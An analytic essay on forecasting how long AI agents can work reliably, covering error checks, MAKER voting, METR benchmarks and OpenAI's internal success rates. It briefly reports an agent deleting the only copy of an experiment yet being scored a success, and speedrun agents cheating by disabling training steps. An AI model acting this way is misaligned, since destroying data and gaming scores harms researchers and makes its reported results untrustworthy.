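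Success on a long project depends on how often the agent makes mistakes and how often they get repaired. Suppose an agent makes a potentially fatal mistake in 10% of its working hours. If the agent or its environment repairs 99% of these mistakes instead of 90%, the hourly risk of a fatal error falls from 1% to 0.1%. As before, that raises the chance of finishing a month-long project from 19% to 85%, even though the agent makes just as many mistakes. Better error recovery can therefore lengthen the tasks an agent completes as much as greater accuracy can. Both better tests and better models can improve recovery.

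Mistakes are also correlated between attempts. An agent that misreads an instruction once may well misread it again, and so may five copies of the agent. Some failures originate outside the agent. Wang, Wen and colleagues found that in 26 of 58 runs of one system, the model provider's content filter had cut off the agent in charge. In nearly all of those runs, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Every copy of an agent running on the same setup would share that fault.

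### Twenty pieces, each checked

The obvious way to contain errors is to cut a project into pieces, check each piece before building on it, and redo the ones that fail. For example, a 160-hour project could be cut into twenty 8-hour pieces. On METR's curve with a slope of 0.85, an agent with a 50% horizon of 40 hours, about what GPT-6 Astra is reported to have, would complete an 8-hour task 80% of the time.

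If nobody checks the pieces, all twenty are good with probability 0.8^20, or about 1%. Now suppose that a check accepts every good piece, misses a share m of the bad ones, and sends the rest back until they pass. If a is the agent's chance of doing a piece correctly, the share of accepted pieces that are good is

a / (a + (1 − a) × m)

and the chance that the whole project is good is this number to the power of twenty. The right-hand column below turns the question round and gives the 50% horizon an agent would need for an 80% chance of getting all twenty pieces right.

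| Bad pieces the check misses | Chance that all twenty are good (40-hour horizon) | Horizon needed for an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 95% | 7 hours |
| 5% | 78% | 46 hours |
| 10% | 61% | 105 hours |
| 20% | 38% | 240 hours |
| 50% | 9% | 700 hours |
| 100% (no check) | 1% | 1,600 hours |

Retries add little work. With a check that misses 10% of bad pieces, the agent needs about 24 attempts to get 20 pieces accepted. Success depends almost entirely on the quality of the check. An agent with a horizon of less than a day would be good enough if the check missed only 1% of bad pieces, but even a horizon of several weeks would be too short if it missed 20%.

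Dividing a project without good checks can lower the chance of success. On the same curve, the agent would complete the undivided 160-hour project 24% of the time, so dividing it helps only if the check catches at least 70% of the bad pieces. Part of the gap between 24% and the 1% chance that all twenty pieces succeed comes from assuming that the pieces are independent. Pieces of the same project would tend to be easy or hard together, which makes the chance that all of them succeed higher than 1%. But an agent that works on the whole project can also go back and repair its earlier work, which it can't do when it sees only one piece.

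The calculation also assumes that every new attempt has the same 80% chance of success, which isn't true of real agents. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) scores consistency on a task as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of repeated runs that succeed. The score is 0 if half the runs succeed and 1 if all or none do. If none do, retries can't help. If 5% of pieces are impossible for the agent, 64% of twenty-piece projects will contain at least one impossible piece.

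If an agent can't do a piece of the project, a perfect check stops the work there until a person steps in. An imperfect check can eventually pass a bad attempt, which is worse. If it independently misses 10% of bad attempts, it has a 65% chance of passing at least one in ten. Repeated retrying is in effect a search for a version that the check wrongly passes, so a sensible system limits the number of attempts and then asks for help.

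*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of more than 1,500 papers, reports that models do not reliably improve their reasoning by correcting themselves unless they have outside evidence. In Sinha and colleagues' task, telling models to recheck the total at each turn helped some of them early on, but the rechecking made them reach the text limit sooner. The reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made new arithmetic mistakes while checking.

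Other models make better checkers, but so far only moderately good ones. Rahman and colleagues asked six leading models to find the first mistake in a run, and the best found it in 27% of the software runs and 32% of the terminal runs. Judging only whether a run had failed was easier, but every model tended either to fail good runs or to pass bad ones. The researchers then trained a small model, Scout, on their human annotations and had it choose the best of several attempts at the same task. This raised the success rate from 81.8% to 90.2% on the terminal tasks, from 75.6% to 78.0% on the software repairs, and from 50.1% to 53.2% on the biological analyses, where Scout had 16 attempts to choose from. Scout had no training in science, and some tasks may have had no good attempt, so these gains understate how well a specialized checker might do. Still, the results are a long way from those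 of a checker that catches 95% of bad work.

### A million steps without an error

Much finer subdivision has allowed one system to complete a task of more than a million steps without an error. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes the system, MAKER, and its test on the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With twenty disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. Reasoning models attempting the puzzle in one go had failed once it had more than a handful of disks.

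MAKER hands out one move at a time. An agent sees the general strategy, the present position of the disks and the previous move, and it returns the next move and the new position. It knows nothing else about the run, so there are no past mistakes in its record to influence it. Several agents answer the same step independently, and the system accepts an answer once it is k votes ahead of every other. If each agent is right with probability p, and in the worst case all the wrong answers agree, the right answer wins with probability

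1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

The chance of a perfect run is the chance of getting a single step right, raised to the power of the number of steps. With an error rate of one in a thousand, a system that took the first answer at every step would practically never finish. Requiring a lead of two votes would give a 35% chance over the million moves, and a lead of three would give 99.9%. At that error rate, each vote added to the required lead allows a run about a thousand times as long at the same reliability, so the required lead grows very slowly with the length of the task.

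The team required a lead of three votes and used GPT-4.1 mini, a small, cheap model without special reasoning training. The system made every move correctly. It also discarded answers that were badly formatted or unusually long, since these often came from an agent whose reasoning had gone wrong. Mistakes weren't entirely independent. On some steps the first two votes were both wrong more often than chance would explain, and one step needed 18 rounds of voting. Discarding suspicious answers made these shared errors less frequent.

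Sinha and colleagues tried voting on their running totals, and it made almost no difference. The most likely reason is that every vote was based on the same long record, and that in the harder version of the task the models were usually wrong before the vote. Voting selects the most common answer, so it removes scattered mistakes but keeps shared ones.

The Towers of Hanoi suits the method in almost every respect. An agent can get all it needs to know about the past from the position of the disks. Each step has one correct answer, so the system can count votes by exact match. The steps are equally hard, and their number is known in advance. Meyerson and colleagues also supplied the strategy. They distinguish "insights", such as finding a plan, from execution, and say that they tested only execution. A short conventional program would solve the puzzle instantly, but they chose it to study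 long runs.

Voting would be hard to apply to larger pieces of work. By the team's own calculations, the expected cost rises exponentially with the number of steps each agent performs, because two independent attempts at a long piece almost never match in every decision. Nobody could settle an 8-hour piece of research by counting identical answers, so someone would have to judge the versions on their merits, which brings back the problem of imperfect checks. The team has begun to extend MAKER with agents that divide the task and vote on the division, and reports promising early results on multiplying long numbers. They write that it is an open question whether there are important problems that can't be split this way.

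### Does a month-long project need a month-long horizon?

Meyerson and colleagues hold that current models already have nearly all the raw intelligence that large projects require, and that organization can supply the rest. Ajeya Cotra takes a more moderate position, in which agents that can reliably do two weeks of work pass parts of a large software project to one another. METR's definition of a long task supports the opposite view, because it excludes anything that many people could do separately. Under that definition, a month-long task is hard to divide, and no amount of organization can replace an agent that can manage the whole task.

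The table of twenty pieces shows how both sides can be right about different projects. If checks miss 5% of bad pieces, a horizon of about a week is enough for a 160-hour project, and it matters little when agents reach a horizon of a month. If checks miss 20%, the agent needs a horizon well over a month to do the same project in pieces. The required horizon therefore depends as much on the available checks as on the project.

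The table leaves out errors in the plan. If the work is divided into the wrong pieces, all twenty can pass their checks and the result will still be useless. A planner who is right 70% of the time limits the whole project's chance of success to 70%, however good the checks are. The failed runs that began with a faulty plan or faulty instructions suggest that this limit is serious. Research plans also change as the work goes on. In the data-ordering project, nobody could have planned on the first day for the runs the researcher had to repeat because of the leaked test questions. A person or agent has to follow the whole month's work closely enough to see when the plan must change, even if others do most of the work.

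Software is the best case for dividing a long task into pieces that can be checked well. In July 2026 agents ported Bun, a program for running JavaScript, to the programming language Rust, with one engineer supervising. A port is a large job, but the old program already defines what the new one has to do, so tests could do most of the checking. If a translated piece behaved differently from the original, a test could fail within minutes and show roughly where to look, and the agent could try again without anyone reading the code. The same kind of feedback let the software agents in Rahman and colleagues' study recover, and here the agents received it repeatedly throughout the port.

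Even here, the check is only as reliable as the tests. Chen and colleagues cite findings that a substantial share of the reported successes on SWE-bench, a benchmark of software repairs, were due to weak tests or to answers that had leaked into the training data. An agent can also pass the tests while causing damage they don't cover. In one run that Rahman and colleagues describe, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted a directory that held the only copy of a long-running experiment. It then finished its task, and the benchmark recorded a success.

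Some AI research work resembles porting software. When Claude speeds up a training program, it can compare the new program's results with the old one's and time both, so it can try hundreds of changes and keep the ones that work. The scoring program and training scripts in the data-ordering project could be tested this way too. But the project is meant to find out whether the new ordering helps, so there is no earlier answer to compare its result with. Tests can confirm that the programs run, the documents arrive in the intended order and the models train normally, but these tests would all have passed while the test questions were leaking into the training data. Having five agents do the project and taking the majority view wouldn't have helped if all five had missed the leak.

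Checking the conclusion itself would require repeating the experiment with independently written code and new test questions, then testing whether the ordering holds on a larger model. This can take as long as the original work and cost much more. A company could afford it for a few important results, but not after every 8-hour piece of work.

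## Where benchmark tasks differ from real research

A program scores every task METR uses to estimate time horizons, so nobody has to repeat a month's work to find out whether an agent succeeded. Real research rarely comes with such a program. Kwa and colleagues list the main differences between the tasks and real work in an appendix to their 2025 paper. Automatic scoring restricts the form an answer can take and leaves less room for judgement. No task involves other agents to work with or compete against. Resources are seldom scarce, and a single mistake seldom does lasting harm, partly because METR has to pay people to attempt the tasks, and tasks that one mistake could ruin would cost more. The task environment also changes little unless the agent changes it.

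Clear instructions and the newcomers' handicap complete the list. The data-ordering project differs from METR's tasks on every point:

| | METR's tasks | The data-ordering project |
|---|---|---|
| Scoring | A program decides | The researcher has to judge whether a small gain is real |
| Goal | Written instructions | She chooses the baseline and what would count as success |
| Other people | None | Colleagues compete for the same computers |
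| Mistakes | Mostly cheap | One leak of test questions spoils every run that used them |
| Surroundings | Mostly still | The cluster fails in the middle of a run |
| Background | None needed beyond general skill | She knows the company's code and its earlier experiments |

Naam points out that any benchmark with mechanical scoring favours clear-cut tasks, because those are the ones a machine can score. METR's choice of such tasks reflects this constraint rather than carelessness.

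### The messiness score

Kwa and colleagues tried to measure how much this matters. They defined 16 "messiness" factors, such as whether a task is novel, limits the agent's resources or takes place in a changing environment, and gave each of the 104 tasks from HCAST and RE-Bench a messiness score.

Among tasks of the same length, models did worse on the messier ones. When the researchers split the tasks into a messier half and a cleaner half, models' success rose over time at a similar rate on both, and the researchers found no sign of a plateau on the messier half.

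The main evidence for applying METR's trend to real work is that AI performance has improved at a similar rate on messier and less messy tasks. If messiness lowers performance without slowing improvement, a forecaster can keep METR's doubling time and add a delay. If AI also improves more slowly on messy work, METR's doubling time is too short for research, and the forecast's error grows every year.

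However, the evidence is thin because each half contains only about 52 tasks. Suppose that horizons on messy tasks had doubled every nine months instead of every seven during the 25 months between GPT-4 and o3. The messy horizon would have ended up shorter by a factor of 1.7. On a curve with a slope of 0.85, that would lower the success rate from 25% to about 17%, or from 13 of the 52 tasks to about nine. Chance could easily produce or hide a difference of four tasks. We could probably have detected progress at half the normal speed, but not a modest slowdown.

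A program scored the messier half of the tasks too, and none of them involved other agents, so the comparison was between very tidy tasks and slightly less tidy ones. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They found little evidence of slower trends on somewhat more realistic tasks, but write that they can't rule out meaningfully slower progress on the tasks that make up a software engineer's job.

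Failed runs suggest that agents had become better at not repeating actions that had already failed. Such repetition accounted for 12 of 31 failures by a late-2023 version of GPT-4, but only 2 of 32 by OpenAI's later model o1. Failures from giving up too early rose from 8 to 16, though o1's failures came from harder tasks. Agents still had trouble when the environment gave no clear feedback or when they had to seek out information themselves.

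Later results somewhat strengthen the case for a similar rate. No model in the 2025 paper succeeded at more than 30% of the messier half. By spring 2026, the best models failed so few of METR's tasks that METR could hardly measure their horizons, so they must have succeeded at most of the messier half. The comparison is loose because METR had replaced or revised many tasks since the paper. Still, this degree of messiness seems to have only delayed agents.

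### Knowing the project

Background knowledge is the one difference METR has measured directly. In the experiment Newman cites, contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the maintainers of METR's code to make the same changes. No model could have seen these changes in training. Agents did about as well as the contractors' times would predict, but worse than the maintainers' times would.

If the ratio held at every length, a 167-hour task for a newcomer would take a maintainer between 9 and 33 hours, or roughly one to four working days. An agent would need another 2.3 to 4.2 doublings before its horizon was a month of a maintainer's time. That would take 8 to 15 months at the fast doubling time of 3.6 months, and 16 to 29 months at the slow one of seven months.

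The ratio probably shrinks as tasks get longer, as one of Newman's readers argued. If it fell from ten on one-hour tasks to two on month-long ones, an agent whose horizon grew from an hour to a month on METR's scale would go from six minutes to 83 hours of a maintainer's time, which is 9.7 doublings instead of 7.4. Measured in maintainers' time, agents would then be improving faster than METR's trend indicates, and the delay would shrink as horizons grew.

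The handicap also depends on what information a company gives its agents. Some of what an insider knows is in documents, old code and records of past experiments, which an agent can read much faster than a new employee can. The rest, such as which colleagues' results tend not to hold up, may not be written down anywhere.

### Passing the tests and being fit to merge

Automatic scoring can also pass work that a careful person would reject. In open-source software, a project's maintainers decide which changes to merge into the main code. METR's *Notes* reports a March 2026 finding that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the changes by recent agents that passed SWE-bench Verified's tests.

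An agent that passes the tests on 80% of tasks would thus produce work fit to merge on about 40%. No single factor converts this gap into a shorter horizon, because the effect depends on how the rejection rate varies with task length. If maintainers rejected half of the passing changes at every task length, the agent's success rate by their standard would stay below 50% even on the shortest tasks, and it would have no 50% horizon. If they rejected few passing changes on short tasks and most on long ones, the horizon would exist but would be shorter than the one measured by tests. A longer horizon on the tests wouldn't fix the problem unless maintainers also accepted a larger share of the passing work.

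METR also cautions that a simple reading of benchmark scores may overestimate how useful agents are "without more elicitation or human feedback". That qualification matters because an agent, like a person, can read a reviewer's comments on an inadequate change and try again. This is consistent with Claude writing most of the code that Anthropic merges. People there still direct the work, so the high share is evidence of how agents perform under supervision and provides little evidence of how good their first unaided attempts are.

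Research code has to meet the maintainers' standard when other people will build on it, as they will with a change to the program that trains a company's main model. A script that a researcher runs once and throws away doesn't have to.

### Tasks that call for judgement

Agents have completed tasks well beyond their measured time horizons when the results were easy to check. Cotra describes agents writing a web browser or a C compiler and porting a very large game, jobs that would take a person many weeks or months. The results were imperfect, but better than the agents' horizons alone would have suggested. METR (2026) similarly found that agents inside AI companies completed projects that would take experts days or weeks when progress was easy to verify, as in reimplementing a program, finding security flaws or making code faster. The agents were significantly weaker at work that required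 strategic judgement, stealth or anticipating an adversary.

At about that time, the longest time horizon METR had measured was roughly 12 hours. An agent could therefore perform better than its horizon suggests on one kind of work and worse on another, so a forecast for AI research depends on how much of the research is of each kind.

The November 2026 update by Kinniment and colleagues tested judgement more directly. In one task, models designed new evaluations of AI systems and METR's researchers scored the designs. This is real research work, similar to the first week of the data-ordering project, when the researcher decides what result would count as success. According to Newsroom America, METR's staff considered none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. It also reports that METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, while models from a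 year earlier were "clearly below the bar".

The two statements conflict if METR's bar for an acceptable attempt is a design the staff would use, but they are compatible if the bar is lower. Either way, models have improved over the year but still fall short of what the researchers need. How much this counts against the agents also depends on how many human first drafts would pass, and many probably wouldn't.

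In another task, models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the move to more creative tests and said he wasn't surprised that models fall short on open-ended tasks. Matt Putz of METR expects that trends will remain difficult to establish for work that is hard to verify. A change from "clearly below" to "borderline above" shows a direction but isn't measured in hours, so nobody can use it to calculate a doubling time or compare it with the horizon trend.

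### The expenditure horizon

Another approach is to choose an open problem on which people are still making progress and compare how much agents and people improve on it for the same money. METR defines the expenditure horizon as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. The agent achieves more below that budget, and the person achieves more above it.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes the first test, on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public competition in which volunteers try to train a language model as fast as possible on standard hardware. Since May 2024, they have cut the time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and separately had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the work behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed, or about $2,500 at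 $150 an hour. METR considers this figure very uncertain. The contributors had spent most of their time on ideas that failed.

The agents started from record number 78, from March 2026, and could spend up to $10,000 per run on their own operation and on experiments. At the estimated rate, a person would gain about 4% for that sum. Claude Opus 4.8 gained about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 about 1%. The apparent gains of GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were noise. The expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300.

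At METR's rate, $3,300 buys about 21 hours of human work. That is the same order of magnitude as the task horizons METR was measuring in early 2026, though for different models. On this problem, at least, the best agents tested were not hundreds of times worse than their benchmark results would suggest. But the speedrun is unusually tidy research, since every attempt is scored by time and the goal never changes. It tests an agent's ability to find previously unknown improvements, but not to decide what is worth improving.

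The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project, but he regarded most as adjustments to settings. He called one low-level optimization by GPT-5.5 the "coolest one". The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish, which improved the result in the test but would be useless in practice.

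METR estimates the total human effort behind the speedrun at about $250,000, and the best expenditure horizon is little more than 1% of that. As on RE-Bench, the agents fell behind people as the budget grew. The models from 2025 had a horizon of zero, and two newer models had horizons above zero. This shows progress, but a doubling time can't be calculated from a starting value of zero.

The test also left out Claude Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, which came later. It measured agents working alone, but people who know when to use an agent might do better than either people or agents by themselves. METR warns that this isn't guaranteed, because in some of its earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it.

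### Witkin's critique

Witkin criticizes METR's study using METR's own list of how its tasks differ from real work. He argues that the results for the messier half of the tasks, where no model passed 30%, have a strong claim to be the headline result because those tasks are closer to an engineer's real work. He also thinks the study would have attracted far less attention if METR had published a graph of those results instead.

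He is right that the messier half was the better guide to what agents could do for an employer in 2025. Its low success rate is weaker evidence against the trend, because success on that half was rising too. If the messier tasks are also longer on average, length explains part of their low success rate, and the horizon already accounts for length.

METR has never claimed that its forecast dates account for the messiness of real research. Megan Kinniment of METR told IEEE Spectrum that the forecasts only extend the trend on METR's own tasks and do not account for real-world factors. Kwa and colleagues go further, writing that benchmarks like theirs may be insufficient for forecasting real-world capabilities. Witkin's criticism therefore applies partly to people who cite the graph without these warnings.

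Witkin also suspects that models had seen some of the answers. METR acknowledges that about 34% of HCAST tasks have public solutions. Witkin identified 35 of the 46 HCAST task families in the 2025 set. Eleven consist of tasks with public solutions, and in another ten the tasks themselves are public. Memorized solutions would raise the time horizons, and could also steepen the trend if newer models had seen more of them. METR's experiment on its own code partly addresses this concern, because the code changes were not public and agents still did about as well as the contractors' times predicted. However, the experiment used so few tasks that it can rule out only a large effect.

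His harshest criticism concerns the people METR timed. METR recruited them mainly through its employees' professional networks and paid them $50 to $100 an hour, so he argues that they earned more by working slowly, but the bonuses he describes complicate this. Everyone who succeeded got half the hourly rate multiplied by the average time people took on the task, and the fastest person also got the full rate multiplied by that average. At $75 an hour, on a task that takes people four hours on average, someone who finishes first in three hours earns $675 ($225 in wages and $450 in bonuses), while someone who succeeds in five hours without being fastest earns $525. The scheme therefore rewards speed in people with a good chance of finishing first, but those who don't expect to can earn more by taking longer.

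In the November reanalysis of the human times, *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), allowing for uncertainty in those times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%, because a task that many people fail is harder than the times from successful attempts suggest.

METR may have given the harder tasks to its stronger people, but this has not been tested. If it did, the times for long tasks are too short compared with those for short tasks, which would compress the upper end of the scale and make progress look slower than it was. ErnestScribbler has asked METR for the data needed to check this.

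### A constant delay or a slower ability

The evidence fits two interpretations. In the first, messiness divides an agent's horizon by a fixed factor. If that factor is ten, the horizon on messy tasks always trails the horizon on clean tasks by 3.3 doublings, which is 12 months at the fast doubling time and 23 months at the slow one. In the second, handling messy work is partly a separate ability that grows more slowly, so the gap widens.

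The table shows how much the choice affects the number of months until the horizon on messy tasks reaches 167 hours, starting from a horizon of 40 hours on clean tasks in September 2026. The first column of results assumes that the horizon on messy tasks grows as fast as the horizon on clean tasks, doubling every 3.6 months, and the other two assume slower growth. On clean tasks, the horizon reaches 167 hours after about seven months. The factors are illustrative and were not measured.

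| Messy horizon today, compared with clean | Doubling every 3.6 months | Doubling every 7 months | Doubling every 12 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times shorter | 13 months | 26 months | 44 months |
| 10 times shorter | 19 months | 38 months | 65 months |
| 30 times shorter | 25 months | 49 months | 84 months |

A large gap between clean and messy work that stays constant can delay month-long messy work about as much as a small gap that widens. A thirtyfold gap causes a delay of 25 months if agents improve at the same rate on both kinds of work, while a threefold gap causes a delay of 26 months if the length of messy tasks they can complete doubles only every seven months. How far agents fall short on real work today is therefore not enough to predict when they will be able to do month-long research.

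Several findings support a constant delay. Performance on the messier half of METR's tasks improved about as fast as on the cleaner half, and later models solved most of both. METR's estimates for fields beyond software also support a constant delay. According to METR's *Featured Research*, they cover nine benchmarks in areas from mathematics to self-driving. However, these benchmarks are also tidier than real research. Of these findings, only the improvement in designing evaluations concerns judgement.

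The main reason to think that AI is improving more slowly on long, messy tasks is Todd's worry that good rewards for them are hard to construct. For example, it may take months to find out whether a research direction was a good choice. If more of companies' progress now comes from reinforcement learning, AI should improve faster on clean tasks than on messy ones. The messiness comparison can't rule this out, because it only covers models up to early 2025, when the shift towards reinforcement learning had only recently begun. Naam argues from OpenAI's and Google's records of their own research tasks that the gap between benchmarks and real work is already large and still growing.

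Neither equal nor unequal growth has been shown to hold for research. The evidence for equal growth comes mostly from tasks a machine can score, while the reason to expect unequal growth applies to tasks a machine can't score. A forecaster who adds a fixed delay to METR's trend is therefore assuming equal growth, which is still in dispute.

Researchers could settle this by testing the same models on two versions of each project. In the first version, the agent would get a full specification and a scoring program. In the second, it would get the sort of brief a manager gives and have to seek out the missing information, and experts would judge the result without knowing whether a person or an agent had produced it. People would also have to do both versions, to show how much longer the second takes them.

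Repeating the test with each new generation of models would distinguish between the two readings fairly quickly. Suppose the gap starts at a factor of ten and the horizon on clean tasks doubles every 3.6 months. After a year, the gap would still be tenfold if messiness is a constant delay, but about thirtyfold if the horizon on messy tasks doubles every seven months. Errors in the human times would matter less than usual, because every model would be compared against the same tasks and times. The main obstacle is the cost of hiring expert judges and people willing to spend weeks on a task.

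Smaller studies would help in the meantime. METR could repeat its comparison of code that passes tests with code that maintainers would merge, using successive models, to see whether maintainers accept a growing share. Companies could also sort the tasks their agents already attempt by how messy they are. OpenAI has published success rates by kind of work, and the latest range from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code that runs finished models. Such figures would show a trend only if the mix of tasks stayed the same. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder work, so the success rate can stay flat while the agents improve.

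## Success rates on research work inside AI companies

On METR's curve with a slope of 0.85, an agent with a 50% horizon of one working week, roughly what The Information reported for GPT-6 Astra, would complete about 90% of tasks that take a person 2.8 hours and 84% of those that take 5.7 hours. OpenAI's estimates for its own agents are much lower. In October 2026, they finished an estimated 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help and 35% of those of four to eight hours, up from 23% and 13% in March.

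The success rates at least doubled in seven months, but they are still about half what the benchmark curve predicts. Forecasts for month-long work differ greatly depending on which of these facts they start from.

### How OpenAI counts a success

METR tests agents on tasks it has prepared, while OpenAI's sample consists of what its researchers asked their coding agents to do during their work. "Researcher" means anyone in the research organization, including people who build its infrastructure or manage projects. The records cover most but not all of their use of agents.

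OpenAI uses an AI system, which it calls an agentic classifier, to judge whether the agent succeeded at each task. It groups the tasks by an estimate of how long each would have taken a person, whereas METR timed people on most of its shorter tasks.

OpenAI counts only tasks for which it can find a ground-truth outcome that settles whether the work succeeded. It drops cases that the classifier marks as uncertain, and in September it also left out any point on its chart with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users. If, for example, the classifier marked a fifth of the tasks in a band as uncertain and agents succeeded at 46% of the rest, the true success rate could be anywhere from 37% to 57%. Agents tend to be weakest where results are hard to verify, so the exclusions probably make them look better than they are.

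The September report covered January to July and showed how often agents succeeded and how often people intervened. Over the previous six months, more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had involved at least one intervention, so including those tasks more than doubled the success rate. The November figures count only successes without intervention, and according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026), OpenAI had also updated its method. The rates for March and October both come from the newer method, so they can be compared with each other but not with the September chart.

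Counting every intervention against the agent can understate its success rate. A researcher may interrupt because she has changed her mind, or to save an hour by giving a hint when the agent would have succeeded without it. The success rate can also be overstated. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work that appears complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct. If the classifier overlooks these mistakes, it counts the task as a success.

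### Which kinds of work succeed

OpenAI also broke down its success rates for August to mid-October by kind of work. The table's rates for technical questions and for building environments come from the Russian technology site iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

| Kind of work | Success without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs for problems | 79% |
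| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving (running finished models) | 25% |

In the data-ordering project, an agent could take over most of the monitoring of training runs, but it would need help launching them two times out of three. The researcher's tests for the finished models are closest to the category with a 29% success rate, which is worrying because leaked test questions nearly ruined her project.

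The breakdown doesn't control for task length, so the success rate may be high for monitoring partly because each request is small, and low for inference code partly because the jobs are large. The categories also differ in breadth, since analysis is a whole phase of research in Epoch AI's scheme, while monitoring is one activity within the running phase.

Agents did little of the first phase, which is deciding what to work on. High-level planning made up a minimal share of the text that OpenAI's agents produced between January and August. In interviews reported in Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026), researchers who worked on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) credited people with every central idea they named for GPT-6 Astra. For its successor GPT-6.2 Astra, released on 18 November, they described developing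 ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said the main idea was his own but had worked well only after Codex suggested a change.

Agents that fail at more than half of longer tasks can still be very useful to people who are there to help them. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers preferred working with OpenAI's latest internal model to working with a mid-career engineer and a model from 2024. In a separate survey of 101 people, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's headcount for three months to keep the agents. Both questions were hypothetical, and people often overrate tools they enjoy, but the answers make sense if a researcher loses only a few minutes to a failed attempt. Failures on an unsupervised month-long task would take longer to notice.

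### Naam's comparison

Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* argues that the internal records contradict the best-known forecasts. He estimates that OpenAI's agents succeed 80% of the time on real research tasks of about 16 minutes, after adjusting upward for ambiguous or impossible requests and faults in the agents' tools. For Google, he estimates the same success rate on tasks of about nine minutes, using a similar chart that the company published with its Gemini 4 Argon model. Google's chart covers a single period, so it doesn't show a trend.

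Naam compares these horizons with the 80% horizons he projects from the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index. The projected horizon is almost nine hours for OpenAI, 33 times the real one, and about six hours for Google, 41 times the real one. The original *AI 2027* scenario overestimates the real horizons by a factor of more than 100. Naam also disputes a chart by Benjamin Todd, who used Anthropic's internal capability index to estimate that the most powerful available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

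A horizon that doubles every 3.6 months would close a 33-fold gap in a year and a half, and Naam himself notes that even a hundredfold difference is only about seven doublings. His case against the forecasts therefore depends more on his second claim, that the gap is widening. He writes that from June to October, OpenAI's 80% horizon on real work grew far more slowly than projected.

TechRadar reports that OpenAI's own version of the Epoch index has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025. At Naam's rate of five points per doubling, the 80% horizon should double every 3.7 months, and so slightly more than double between June and October. If the horizon barely grew in that period, benchmark scores were improving without a matching gain in how reliably agents did their work.

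Naam writes that the forecasters had no data from real work when they built their models, and he doesn't accuse them of carelessness. *AI 2027* had warned that real tasks might be much harder for agents than METR's tasks of the same length.

### A curve through two bands

The two published bands allow a rough check on the trend. The results below are calculated from OpenAI's percentages, and neither OpenAI nor Naam has published them.

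METR's formula can be rearranged to give the number of failures for each success:

(1 − p) / p = (t/h)^β

As before, t is the time the task takes a human, h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve. The geometric midpoint of each band serves as its representative length. This is 2.8 hours for the two-to-four-hour band and 5.7 hours for the four-to-eight-hour band, which is exactly twice as long before rounding.

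In March, agents failed 3.35 times for each success in the shorter band (77% divided by 23%) and 6.69 times in the longer one. Doubling the length doubled the ratio, so β was 1. The 50% horizon was 2.8 hours divided by 3.35, or about 51 minutes. In October, the ratios were 1.17 and 1.86. Doubling the length multiplied the ratio by only 1.58, so β was 0.66 and the curve was much flatter.

| | March | October | Implied doubling time |
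|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |

The same four percentages thus imply that agents' 50% horizon is growing nearly as fast as on METR's benchmark, while their 80% horizon, which Naam follows, is barely growing.

The 80% horizons are much less certain than the 50% ones. They lie far outside the data, since the shortest task in either band takes two hours, and they depend on the slope of a line through only two points. If October's success rate in the longer band had been three percentage points lower or higher, at 32% or 38%, the 50% horizon would have stayed between 2.0 and 2.3 hours. The 80% horizon would have been 28 minutes at the lower rate and 7 minutes at the higher one. The lower rate gives a longer 80% horizon because it makes the curve steeper.

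It is also possible that the slope never changed. A single slope of 0.83 for both months fits all four rates to within about 1.5 percentage points:

| | 2–4 hours, March | 4–8 hours, March | 2–4 hours, October | 4–8 hours, October |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's estimate | 23% | 13% | 46% | 35% |
| Curves with one slope | 22% | 14% | 47% | 34% |

With these curves, the 50% horizon grows from 37 minutes to 2.5 hours and the 80% horizon from 7 minutes to 28 minutes. Both double every 3.5 months, about the same pace as METR's latest trend. Errors in the estimated times or the classifier's labels could easily be one or two percentage points, so we can't tell from the two bands whether agents' reliability on real work is stagnating or growing as fast as everything else.

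The difference is enormous for month-long work. The next table extends each trend from October 2026 to 167 hours.

| | 50% horizon reaches a month | 80% horizon reaches a month |
|---|---|---|
| Slope changes between March and October | May 2029 | 2041 |
| Slope stays the same | July 2028 | March 2029 |

These dates show how much Naam's conclusion depends on the shape of the curve, but they are not reliable forecasts. The least reliable is 2041, which extrapolates more than 14 years from a three-minute change over seven months. The dates for the 50% horizon differ by less than a year.

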